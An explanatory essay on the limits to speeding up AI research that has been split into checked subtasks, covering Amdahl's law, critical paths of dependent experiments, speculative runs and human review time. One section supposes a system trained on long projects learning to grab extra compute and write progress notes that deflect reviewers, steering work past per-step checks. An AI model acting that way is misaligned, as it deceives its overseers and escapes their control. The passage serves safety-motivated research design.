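# How Much Decomposed AI Research Can Be Sped Up: Dependent Experiments, Human Planning and Who Directs the Work

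## What decomposed AI research is and what limits its speed

AI research and development is the work of building better AI systems, including collecting data, inventing training methods, running experiments and interpreting the results. Companies now give a growing part of this work to AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), this is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

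One way to reach such a goal is to train a system on long research projects until it can run them alone. In decomposed research, people instead divide the work into short subtasks, each with its own instructions. AI systems do the subtasks, and somebody checks each result before anyone builds on it, so no system needs training on a long project. This approach appeals to researchers who worry about what AI systems might learn from long projects. But it takes time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and people have to plan the subtasks and review what comes back.

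### One cycle of research, cut into subtasks

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI research as four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. Analysing the results leads to new ideas, so the activities form a loop.

Suppose a team suspects that duplicate documents in its training text are making a small language model worse at mathematics. Its first question is whether removing the duplicates raises the model's score on a maths test. Someone writes a filter that finds near-copies and a script that scores a model on the test. The team then trains two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, and waits for the runs to finish. It compares the scores and works out whether the gap is larger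 than chance alone would produce. If the score rose by less than the team had hoped, the filter may have been too lenient, or it may have removed useful worked examples that merely looked alike. Each possibility is a new question, and the team repeats the process to test it.

Most of that round splits easily into pieces for AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other software over many steps:

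| Subtask | Instructions | Check before anyone uses the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the filter | Find and drop near-copies in this text | Run it on a sample with known copies planted in it |
| Write the scoring script | Score any model on this test | Score an old model whose result the team knows |
| Launch the runs | Train two models that differ only in their text | Compare the two configuration files line by line |
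| Watch the runs | Report crashes and odd behaviour | Compare the report with the logs |
| Compare the scores | Compute the gap and its likely chance variation | Recompute both from the raw outputs |

An agent could do any of these five subtasks without knowing what the project is for. Somebody still had to pick the question, choose the subtasks and their order, read the results, and choose the next round of subtasks. That work is orchestration, and the person, program or AI system that does it is the orchestrator.

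The order of subtasks matters because some can overlap and others can't. Two agents can write the filter and the scoring script at the same time, but nobody can launch the runs before the filter exists, compare the scores before the runs finish, or sensibly choose the next question before seeing the comparison. Each of these is a serial dependency, meaning that the second step can't start until the first has produced its result, no matter how many agents are added.

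A real laboratory does many more things than this. The most detailed public list comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Epoch named the list after a US government database of occupations and their tasks, which its researchers found far too coarse for the purpose. Epoch's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, drawn from a literature review and brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The duplicates project involves all six, some only lightly. For example, Epoch's Run category includes monitoring training runs, which is part of the project, but also maintaining large computer clusters and the systems that serve models to customers, which are not.

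Epoch's researchers split a task whenever it contained subtasks that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. They made finer splits where the work calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage such decisions. They rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no role. Decomposed research needs something like a 3 or a 4 on the tasks it hands out. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective and warn that a list modelled on human workflows could miss important tasks if future AI systems do research differently.

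Agents' success rates vary a lot by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates, from the company's own measurements, how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the overall rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures by category for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. At the rates OpenAI reports, an agent monitoring the duplicates runs would usually succeed, and one launching them would fail about two times in three. Decomposed research can tolerate such failures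 as long as the check catches them, since each then requires another attempt and some of a reviewer's time.

OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by a six-phase framework from Epoch, and Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained rare even as agent use grew across the stages of research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop, divides the work by job. Research engineers write code, watch experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time. According to the report, AI was most valuable at that time for the engineers' tasks. Orchestration consists mostly of the scientists' tasks, so agents have done least in the part of research that decomposition leaves for last.

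### Why keep the training short

Long-horizon training rewards a system for the outcome of a long series of its own actions. A developer could give a system the whole duplicates project, let it work for weeks, and reward it if the final model scores well. That reward strengthens whatever the system did along the way, including things nobody looked at. Suppose it asked for more computing time than it needed early on because spare capacity was useful later, or wrote its progress notes so that reviewers would leave it alone. Training would reinforce both habits. The fear is that enough of this training produces a system with hidden aims that nobody chose. Toner and colleagues report that several people at their workshop stressed the risk that unwanted goals emerge by accident in training, and the possibility that agents with such goals would use automated AI research for their own ends. They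 present this as one of the more speculative dangers. The further claim that long-horizon training in particular produces such goals is a hypothesis.

Checks on single subtasks would be a poor defence against a hidden long-range goal. A reviewer can see whether the filter catches copies and whether the scores match the logs, but a system could pass every such check and still steer the project by picking, among several reasonable experiments, the one that suits its goal. The pattern would show only across dozens of choices, and each reviewer sees one. Step-level training targets the incentive instead, by rewarding each short step by itself and passing no reward back from later outcomes, so a system never gains during training by giving something up now for a later benefit. If the hypothesis is right, that makes hidden long-range goals less likely, but it doesn't rule them out, since language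 models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people pursuing long plans.

The idea of building powerful AI out of bounded pieces goes back to Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of very advanced AI had pictured it as a single mind pursuing its goals. He focused instead on the research and development that produces AI systems and on the tasks those systems perform for people, which he called services. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described research and development as "A bunch of tasks to automate". On his account, AI can also take over the tasks of AI research, so AI technology could improve itself at an accelerating rate through many separate systems, with people setting the goals. Agents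 would be one kind of product among others, and progress would not depend on them.

In Drexler's proposal, a service delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time, according to a summary of his work cited by Sotala (2020) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A superhuman translator would count as a service, however much it knew about the world. So would a system that learns by trial and error in episodes, which are attempts with a definite end. An episode could last for weeks and still be bounded, but rewarding a system at the end of it would be long-horizon training. Decomposed research is stricter than Drexler's proposal because it divides work into bounded tasks and also requires short-horizon training.

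Drexler was optimistic about speed. In a chapter of his report titled "Human oversight need not impede fast, recursive AI technology improvement", he separates human participation in research from guidance and monitoring, which he thinks can operate outside the central loop. If people guide from outside the loop, their hours add nothing to the length of a project. In the duplicates example, people are inside the loop because each round waits for a person to read the comparison and choose what comes next, so all of their hours add to the project's length.

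### Amdahl's law and a 200-hour project

Speedup is the time a project took before a change divided by the time it takes after. A project that drops from 200 hours to 100 has a speedup of 2.

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on speedups. He was writing about computers with many processors, and his point was that the part of a program that has to run in sequence restricts what extra processors can gain. The reasoning works for any job in which some parts get faster and others don't. Call the original time 1, and let a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

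speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero but 1 − *p* does not change, so the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose the duplicates project takes 200 hours over several rounds: 100 hours of coding and analysis, 40 hours of human planning and review, and 60 hours of waiting for experiments to finish. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. If AI agents take over the coding and analysis and nothing else changes, the accelerated share *p* is 100/200, or 0.5.

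| Coding and analysis go faster by | Hours of coding and analysis | Hours for the whole project | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no change) | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 times | 50 | 150 | 1.33 |
| 5 times | 20 | 120 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 10 | 110 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 1 | 101 | 1.98 |
| no limit | 0 | 100 | 2 |

Accelerating the coding and analysis can at most double the speed of the project. When that work is 10 times faster, planning, review and waiting already make up 100 of the remaining 110 hours. Going from 10 to 100 times faster would be a major technical achievement but would save only nine more hours. Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's data describes a more general form of this problem, in which tasks that are hard to automate take up a larger share of researchers' workloads as the rest shrinks, and could come to constrain progress.

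AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law to AI research as a whole. It argues that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts that suit AI would give only a small overall speedup. That is right for the 200-hour project, where speeding up half the work a hundredfold gives an overall speedup of 1.98. But the result depends on *p*, the share of the work that AI accelerates. If AI sped up 99% of the work a hundredfold, the overall speedup would be about 50. The post also attributes the limit to the slowest component, but when the parts follow one another, all the unaccelerated work counts. In the 200-hour project, the 60 hours of waiting and the 40 hours of human work together cap the speedup at 2.

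The main question is therefore the size of the share *p*, and a list of tasks can be misleading because it leaves out time spent waiting. Even if agents scored a 5 on every one of Epoch's sixty-odd tasks, the training runs would take just as long.

The two-part formula also relies on assumptions that don't hold in real projects. It adds up the hours as if they ran end to end, but a person can often review one result while waiting for another, which makes the true total shorter. It also assumes that speeding up one part doesn't affect the others, when it may make them take longer. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, and Chan and colleagues expect that more AI in the process could shift people towards verifying experiments. If agents' code increased planning and review from 40 hours to 60, the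 project would still take 120 hours even with instant coding, and the best possible speedup would fall from 2 to 1.67.

Finally, the formula assumes a project of fixed size. Teams that can write code faster may run more experiments instead of finishing the same project sooner. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though by then the company had more computing power as well as more agents. To speed up the same project by more than a factor of 2, a team has to shorten the 60 hours of waiting or the 40 hours of planning and review.

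## Finding and shortening the chain of dependent experiments

In the 200-hour project, the team spends 60 hours waiting for models to train. Suppose each training run takes 6 hours and the team does ten rounds, each with one run on the raw text and one on the latest filtered text. The twenty runs take 120 hours of computing, but the team waits only 60 because the two runs in each round happen at the same time. More machines wouldn't shorten that wait, because each version of the filter depends on how the last one did.

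### Total work and the critical path

A team can work out this limit for any project in four steps:

1. List the experiments and how long each one takes.
2. For each experiment, note which results it needs before it can start.
3. Add up all the durations. The sum is the total work, *T1*, which is how long the experiments would take on a single machine.
4. Find the chain of dependent experiments with the largest total duration. This is the critical path, and its length, *Tc*, is how long the experiments would take with unlimited machines.

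In the duplicates project, the ten runs on raw text don't depend on other experiments because the filter doesn't affect them. They differ only in their random starting points, so their scores show how much results vary by chance. Each filtered run after the first depends on the comparison before it. *T1* is 120 hours, and the longest chain is the ten filtered runs, so *Tc* is 60 hours.

On *P* machines the experiments can't finish sooner than *T1*/*P*, because that is the time the work takes when every machine is always busy. They can't finish sooner than *Tc* either. There is also an upper limit:

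max(*T1*/*P*, *Tc*) ≤ time ≤ *Tc* + (*T1* − *Tc*)/*P*

The upper limit holds as long as no machine sits idle while a run is ready to start. In any hour, either all *P* machines are busy or at least one is idle. When a machine is idle, every run that could start has already started, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most *Tc* hours. If it happens for exactly *Tc* hours, at least one machine is working throughout them, so at most *T1* − *Tc* hours of work are left for the fully busy time, which *P* machines finish in at most (*T1* − *Tc*)/*P* hours. With fewer partly idle hours, the total is lower.

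| Machines | Shortest possible time (hours) | Longest time with no needless idling (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 |
| 10 | 60 | 66 |
| 100 | 60 | 60.6 |

The order of the runs determines whether the work takes 60 or 90 hours on two machines. If the team does the ten raw-text runs first, both machines are busy for 30 hours, and then one sits idle for 60 while the other works through the chain. If the team starts the chain immediately and does the raw-text runs on the other machine, everything finishes in 60 hours. Runs on the critical path should therefore go first.

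The method needs a full list of dependencies, which a research team doesn't have at the start because each result shapes the next experiment. *T1* and *Tc* are easiest to calculate from the logs of a finished project. A full calculation would also include the human time between rounds in the critical path.

### How much time automated projects spend waiting

Several recent projects in which AI agents did machine learning research have published time logs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents averaged 4 to 13 hours per paper, and experiments took up 67–83% of that time. In the four-day campaign in *Athanor* (2026), agents spent about 9% of their roughly 416 hours reasoning or running tools and the rest waiting for jobs to finish. If the agents had thought infinitely fast, the campaign would have been only about a tenth shorter.

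The waiting doesn't prove that a chain is the problem, though, because the agents may have been waiting for a free machine (the *T1*/*P* limit) or for the result of an earlier job (the *Tc* limit). In *Athanor*, the GPUs (the chips that train the models) sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time, which fits either limit. Adding machines and seeing whether the project gets shorter would tell the two apart.

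In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents could launch several experiments at once, and the time per experiment on a small language model fell by a factor of 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four. The speedups were below 2 and 4 because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. Amdahl's law fits both figures if about 70% of the original time was work that extra GPUs could share, which would cap the speedup at a little over 3. When experiments are very short, reasoning takes up a larger share of the time. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where each simulation took well under a minute, the agent in charge of the research accounted for 41% of the total time.

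Throughput can also make a project look more parallel than it is. Ten agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) completed 18.15 trials an hour, about 80% of ten times one agent's rate. They lost the rest to sharing GPUs, a job queue and a notes file. But trials per hour counts every run equally, whether or not any later choice depended on it, so it doesn't measure the length of the chain of dependent experiments.

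Most published logs also leave out which jobs waited for which. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) worked for about ten weeks and submitted roughly 150 jobs, with a median run of 2.5 hours. If every job had taken the median time, running them one after another would have taken only about 375 of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks. But the jobs used 2,400 GPU-hours, or 16 each on average, so some must have used several GPUs or run far longer than the median. Without knowing the dependencies between jobs, nobody can work out the critical path from these totals.

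### Where the chain comes from

Part of the chain is inside the training run. Training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small updates, and each update starts from the weights left by the last one. More chips can make each update faster, up to a point, but they can't compute the thousandth update before the 999th. So on given hardware, a team can't shorten a 6-hour run by splitting it into parts that run at the same time.

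Other links in the chain come from how researchers work. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew at its usual rate. That would multiply research labour by 900.

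Most of the five said the run time of experiments would be the main remaining constraint. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for computing power. These are different limits, although Forethought calls both a compute bottleneck. More machines would clear a backlog but would not shorten a sequence of long experiments in which each depends on the one before.

The interviews also show why researchers accept such sequences. They usually run a small version of an experiment before a large one, which catches most bugs with little compute, but the large run has to wait. They also choose each experiment in light of earlier results. One interviewee's definition of a "bug" included running an experiment, seeing the results and only then realising that the question was misguided. More parallel computing would not have revealed that sooner unless somebody had already thought of the better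 question.

Their estimates varied widely. The last column of this table refers only to the experimental part of a project:

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall pace of progress | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years' progress in 4–5 years | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
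| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' progress in 3–4 years | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' progress in 1–2 years | 15–20% |

By Amdahl's law, if so much extra labour made a project only 1.5 times faster, then labour can't shorten about two-thirds of the original time. If it made the project 10 times faster, that share is a tenth or less. So the first and fourth researchers disagree mainly about how much of a project is unavoidable waiting. Five people from the interviewers' own networks can't settle that, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before agents could do much research, so none of them had seen a real project speed up in this way.

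### Starting experiments before their turn

A team can avoid waiting for a result by launching a speculative experiment, which starts before anyone knows whether its result will be needed. Suppose each filtered run in the duplicates project either improves the score or doesn't, and each outcome calls for a different next run. The team could launch the current run together with both possible follow-ups and ignore the one it doesn't need. Two steps of the chain then take 6 hours instead of 12, but require three runs instead of two. Collapsing three steps into one round takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 runs, and collapsing *k* steps takes 2^*k* − 1.

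| Steps collapsed into one round | Rounds | Filtered runs | Hours of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 6 |

Collapsing pairs is worthwhile, since it saves 30 hours with five extra runs. Going from pairs to blocks of five saves another 18 hours but takes 47 more runs, and going from there to a single round saves 6 more hours but takes 961 more runs. Collapsing pairs also raises the cap on the whole project's speedup from 2 to about 2.9, because with instant coding only 30 hours of waiting and 40 hours of planning and review remain. Doing all 1,023 runs in a single round would raise the cap only to about 4.3.

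The cost of the extra runs matters because computing is usually the expensive part of automated research. *Athanor*'s campaign cost about $11,800, including about $10,800 for GPU time. The number of runs also grows faster when a step has more than two possible outcomes. With three outcomes per step, collapsing ten steps in pairs takes 20 runs instead of ten, and collapsing all ten together takes 29,524.

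Markov chain Monte Carlo methods in statistics have the same problem. They explore a set of possibilities by proposing one move at a time and accepting or rejecting it, and each proposal starts from the result of the last decision. *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching* (2014) describes the possible sequences of decisions as a branching tree. Spreading *J* processors across all the branches gives a speedup of only about log₂ *J*, so a thousand processors would make the method about ten times faster.

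Betting on the likely branch takes fewer runs than covering every branch. If the team guesses each result correctly with probability *q* and launches *k* runs along the guessed path, it completes an average of 1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*k*−1) steps per round. With *q* at 0.8, five runs complete about 3.4 steps on average, whereas covering every branch takes seven runs to complete three. Adding runs never raises the average above 1/(1 − *q*). *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) reports a classic result that the best acceptance rate in one common case is 0.234, so guessing "reject" every time is right about 77% of the time, which caps the speedup at roughly 4.3.

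Better guesses raise the cap. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) applies the idea to a method that improves a language model's answer by repeatedly rewriting part of it and keeping or discarding each change. In tests of one version with one language model, one outcome was at least 99% likely in 67–95% of these decisions. The median speedups were still only 1.7 to 2.3, partly because each batch of guesses took longer to compute than a single step.

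Guessing is harder in open-ended work. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model predicted a slower agent's next action in games, online shopping and web search. The predictions were right up to 55% of the time and saved up to 20% of the running time. In *AOSpec* (2026), the accuracy of guessed action sequences fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. The paper gives training metrics as an example of information an agent can get only by running the job.

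Speculation is awkward to use in research because the results of good experiments are hard to predict. If the team were 95% sure that the new filter would help, it would probably skip the test. The team waits for results it can't predict, where *q* is near 0.5 and running only the predicted branch in advance completes fewer than two steps per round on average. Speculation works best on safety checks that nearly always pass. A team can start the large run while the small test is still going and cancel it if the test fails. For the rest of the chain, the team also has to know what it would do after each outcome, and write the code for it, before the result is known.

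### Searching and learning in batches

Some chains come from a search for the best value of one setting. Suppose the filter has a strictness dial with 1,024 positions, and beyond some position it starts to delete useful worked examples. If the team looks for the strictest safe position by testing one at a time, each run can halve the remaining range, so the search takes ten rounds. With *P* tests at once, each round divides the remaining range into *P* + 1 parts and keeps one, which makes the search log₂(*P* + 1) times as fast.

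Running three tests at once finishes the search in five rounds and 15 runs. Running 31 at once takes two rounds and 62 runs, and finishing in one round takes 1,023 runs. These numbers match the table of speculative runs because a binary search is itself a chain of dependent tests, each with two possible results.

Other searches lose much less when the team runs them in batches. Suppose the team wants the best filter from a fixed list, but scores are noisy, so it has to try each filter many times. This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The standard measure of failure is regret, the total score lost by not using the best filter from the start. Learning from each trial before choosing the next keeps regret lowest, but the trials then have to run one at a time.

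*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method for splitting *T* trials into *B* batches. Its regret guarantee is worse than the best one-at-a-time guarantee by a factor of about *T*^(1/*B*), ignoring constants. For a million trials, that factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and about 2.7 with fourteen. Using fourteen batches means waiting for results fourteen times instead of a million. If only the worst case matters, even fewer batches are enough. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that two options need only about log₂ log *T* batches, which is roughly four for a million trials. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (2019) has an algorithm that gives *K* learners a speedup close to *K* if they share results about ln *K* times, which is about seven times for a thousand learners.

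Choosing trials in batches requires more extra trials when some options are much harder to tell apart than others, because early results would have shown which options needed more trials. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) proves that in some such problems the penalty in trials for choosing them all in advance grows as a power of the number of options. Adjusting between rounds also saves samples when learning a single rule that has to work for several populations. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), when a perfect rule exists, a few rounds are enough for the number of samples needed to grow with *d* + *k*, where *k* is the number of populations and *d* measures how complex the rules are. With no adjustment between rounds, it grows with *d* × *k*. If both are 100, that is 200 against 10,000, leaving aside smaller factors. When no perfect rule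 exists, the known algorithms that use the fewest samples need many more rounds.

So a few rounds of feedback give most of the benefit, at least in problems with a fixed list of options. Projects with agents already run experiments in parallel batches. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on cloud machines, gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 16 GPUs and a small training script to improve. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, many of them in waves of 10 to 13. In one wave it tested six model widths at once, saw the trend and chose the best. With a single GPU it had changed one thing at a time. If every wave had contained 10 to 13 experiments, the 910 experiments would have formed a chain of only 70 to 90 rounds. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents ran a search of 10,000 experiments. They turned three to five ideas per cycle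 into about 25 variants, and neither agent went through more than 864 cycles.

These are mostly searches over known settings, which is where the theory applies. In the duplicates project, though, the team might learn that the filter is deleting worked examples that only look alike, and then think of one that compares final answers instead of wording. They couldn't have included that filter in an earlier batch because they hadn't thought of it yet.

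### Smaller and shorter runs

A team can also shorten the experiments in the chain without removing any. In the duplicates project, it could train a smaller model for one hour at each step and do one full 6-hour run at the end, which would cut the wait from 60 hours to 16.

A small run can give the wrong result. One of Forethought's interviewees said that generative adversarial networks, an image-making method in which two networks train against each other, may fail at small scale but work at large scale. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

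If each small run has a 5% chance of misleading the team, all ten runs in a chain are right only about 60% of the time. When the final full-size run disappoints, the team has to find out which step went wrong. If only one did, it can search the ten steps by halves, which takes at most four more full runs, or 24 hours. Redoing the chain from there adds at most another 16 hours. Including the first pass, the total is at most 56 hours, still slightly faster than doing every step at full size. This calculation leaves out techniques that work only at full size. The small run will reject them, and nothing later in the project will show the mistake.

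Stopping a run early has a similar trade-off. If the team could recognise five of its ten filtered runs as failures after 2 hours, the chain would shrink from 60 hours to 40, but the team would sometimes stop a run that was about to recover. Forethought lists early stopping and constant monitoring among the gains that abundant AI labour might bring, but its interviewees disagreed about whether better-run experiments would help a little or a lot. Both methods also need repeats, because a small gain can be luck. Repeats add to the total work, but they can run in parallel, so they don't lengthen the chain.

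### More agents on the same problem

None of this requires more agents, but companies are likely to have plenty of them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The revised version covers 260 combinations of agent setup, task set and model. The teams ranged from agents that worked separately and pooled their answers to agents that took orders from a central orchestrator.

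Results depended on whether the task could be split into independent parts. On financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news, the team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each move depends on the last, all four kinds of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team gave one agent the recipe and another an inventory check, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Averaged over all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied enormously.

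Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agents equal budgets of tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write), so the study measures how often they succeeded, not how long they took. A company might gladly pay for extra tokens to finish sooner. The tasks were also tiny next to a research project, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Under the strictest statistical check, the only clear predictor of performance was how well a single agent did on the task. The study does support the claim that dividing a short chain of steps among several agents can make the work worse, even before counting the time. Communication grew quickly with team size, and they estimate that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too few tokens left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency doesn't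 rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that more structured coordination keeps the overhead down.

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a way to compare the returns to agent and human effort. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more for the same money.

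METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 since May 2024. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It then ran agents built on six models, giving each up to $10,000, five days and 32 GPUs.

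Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. They made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, roughly the gain from one or two human contributions. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost of a 1% gain. They would drop to $120 and $160 if that cost were $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it were $10,000.

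For the newer models, gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget brought a similar improvement. Parallel search also gives logarithmic returns, but dependent experiments probably didn't cause the pattern here, because a speedrun takes about a minute and a half and the agents could run many at once. METR says running them in parallel seemed to cut waiting and let the agents spend their budget on reasoning at about twice the rate. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower that cost without improving the best result much.

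The agents seem to have run short of good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the two human contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two did most of their work on a single GPU and spent much of their time on ideas that failed.

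## Measuring and reducing the human work of planning and review

In the duplicates project, new ideas come out of the 40 hours people spend on planning and review, 4 hours in each of the ten rounds. A team has to know what those hours consist of before it can shorten them. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying (telling the agent what to do), decomposing (cutting the task into pieces the agent can handle), checking the output, and correcting mistakes. Liang assumes that the person already knows what they want. In research people often don't, so this breakdown of one round adds a line for choosing the question. The minutes are invented, as is the 40-hour total.

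| Human work | In the duplicates project | Minutes per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing | Read the last comparison and decide what to test next | 60 |
| Decomposing | Split the round into five subtasks and order them | 20 |
| Specifying | Write instructions for each subtask, at 10 minutes each | 50 |
| Checking | Check each result, at 10 minutes each | 50 |
| Correcting | Repair failed subtasks or send them back with better instructions | 60 |

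A real team could fill in the last column by keeping time sheets for a few rounds. Logs of AI sessions are easier to collect but less complete. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used a month of sessions by seven METR technical staff, warns that such logs leave out everything people do without AI. It also warns that the AI model used to estimate how long each task would have taken unaided had been compared with only 34 known times. Logs would also miss most of the choosing, because someone might think about a surprising result for an hour before typing anything.

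### Whether human effort grows with the size of the task

Liang treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants and the person has to spell it out. Checking, correcting and decomposing each cost a fixed amount per decision, written *c*v, *c*c and *c*d. Total human effort is then

*H* = (ν + *c*v + *c*c + *c*d) × *E*

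A task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better agents shrink the numbers in the brackets, but effort stays proportional to *E*.

Liang's simulations count the work of specifying one decision as 1 unit and assume that 30% of decisions are novel. With a weaker agent, a person spends 0.84 units per decision, more than half of it correcting errors. With a stronger agent that catches most of its own errors, the figure drops to 0.36, of which 0.30 is specifying. On these assumptions, better agents mostly remove the work of fixing errors and leave people to specify what they want. But the simulations run the model on chosen numbers, so they can't show whether it describes real work.

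Liang admits that the formula is "essentially bookkeeping", since each part of the effort was proportional to *E* from the start. Liang puts more weight on a second claim, that either an agent can do the whole task and human effort falls to a fixed amount, or human effort stays proportional to *E*. This follows from the assumptions almost as directly, because the sum of four parts of the effort that are each proportional to *E* is also proportional to *E* unless all four are zero. The claim is therefore only as reliable as the five assumptions behind it.

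| Assumption | How it can fail | What happens to human effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions are independent | One instruction settles many later decisions | Specifying grows more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share is novel | The agent guesses some novel decisions correctly | Still proportional, but smaller |
| Checking means inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs check it automatically | Checking falls to a fixed cost |
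| People know what they want at the start | They find out by seeing results | They have to react to results as they come |
| Agents don't learn during a task | An agent picks up the person's preferences as it works | Specifying could grow very slowly |

Liang thinks the claim is most likely to fail if a system learns during the task. If the chance that a decision needs a person stays at 10%, a thousand decisions need 100 human answers and a million need 100,000. If the chance is inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a thousand decisions need about seven answers and a million need about 14. Liang says no current system learns like this, because agents can keep earlier corrections in the text they work from but their weights don't change. An orchestrator can get part of this effect by copying each correction into the instructions for later subtasks.

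Liang's treatment of the independence assumption is weaker. Liang grants that one high-level instruction can settle many decisions, but asserts without a derivation that the work of specifying would still grow nearly as fast as the task "in practice". A rule such as "repeat every comparison five times" takes a minute to write whether it covers ten comparisons or ten thousand.

The assumption that people know what they want fits research worst. Liang thinks the case for proportional effort is stronger when this assumption fails, because people have to stay involved and respond to what the agents find. But in the duplicates project, people respond once per round, however many decisions the agents made in between. If a round tests twelve versions of the filter instead of one, someone still reads one comparison and picks one next question, though the comparison takes longer to read. The work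 of choosing what to do next therefore grows mainly with the number of rounds, so running experiments in larger batches reduces it.

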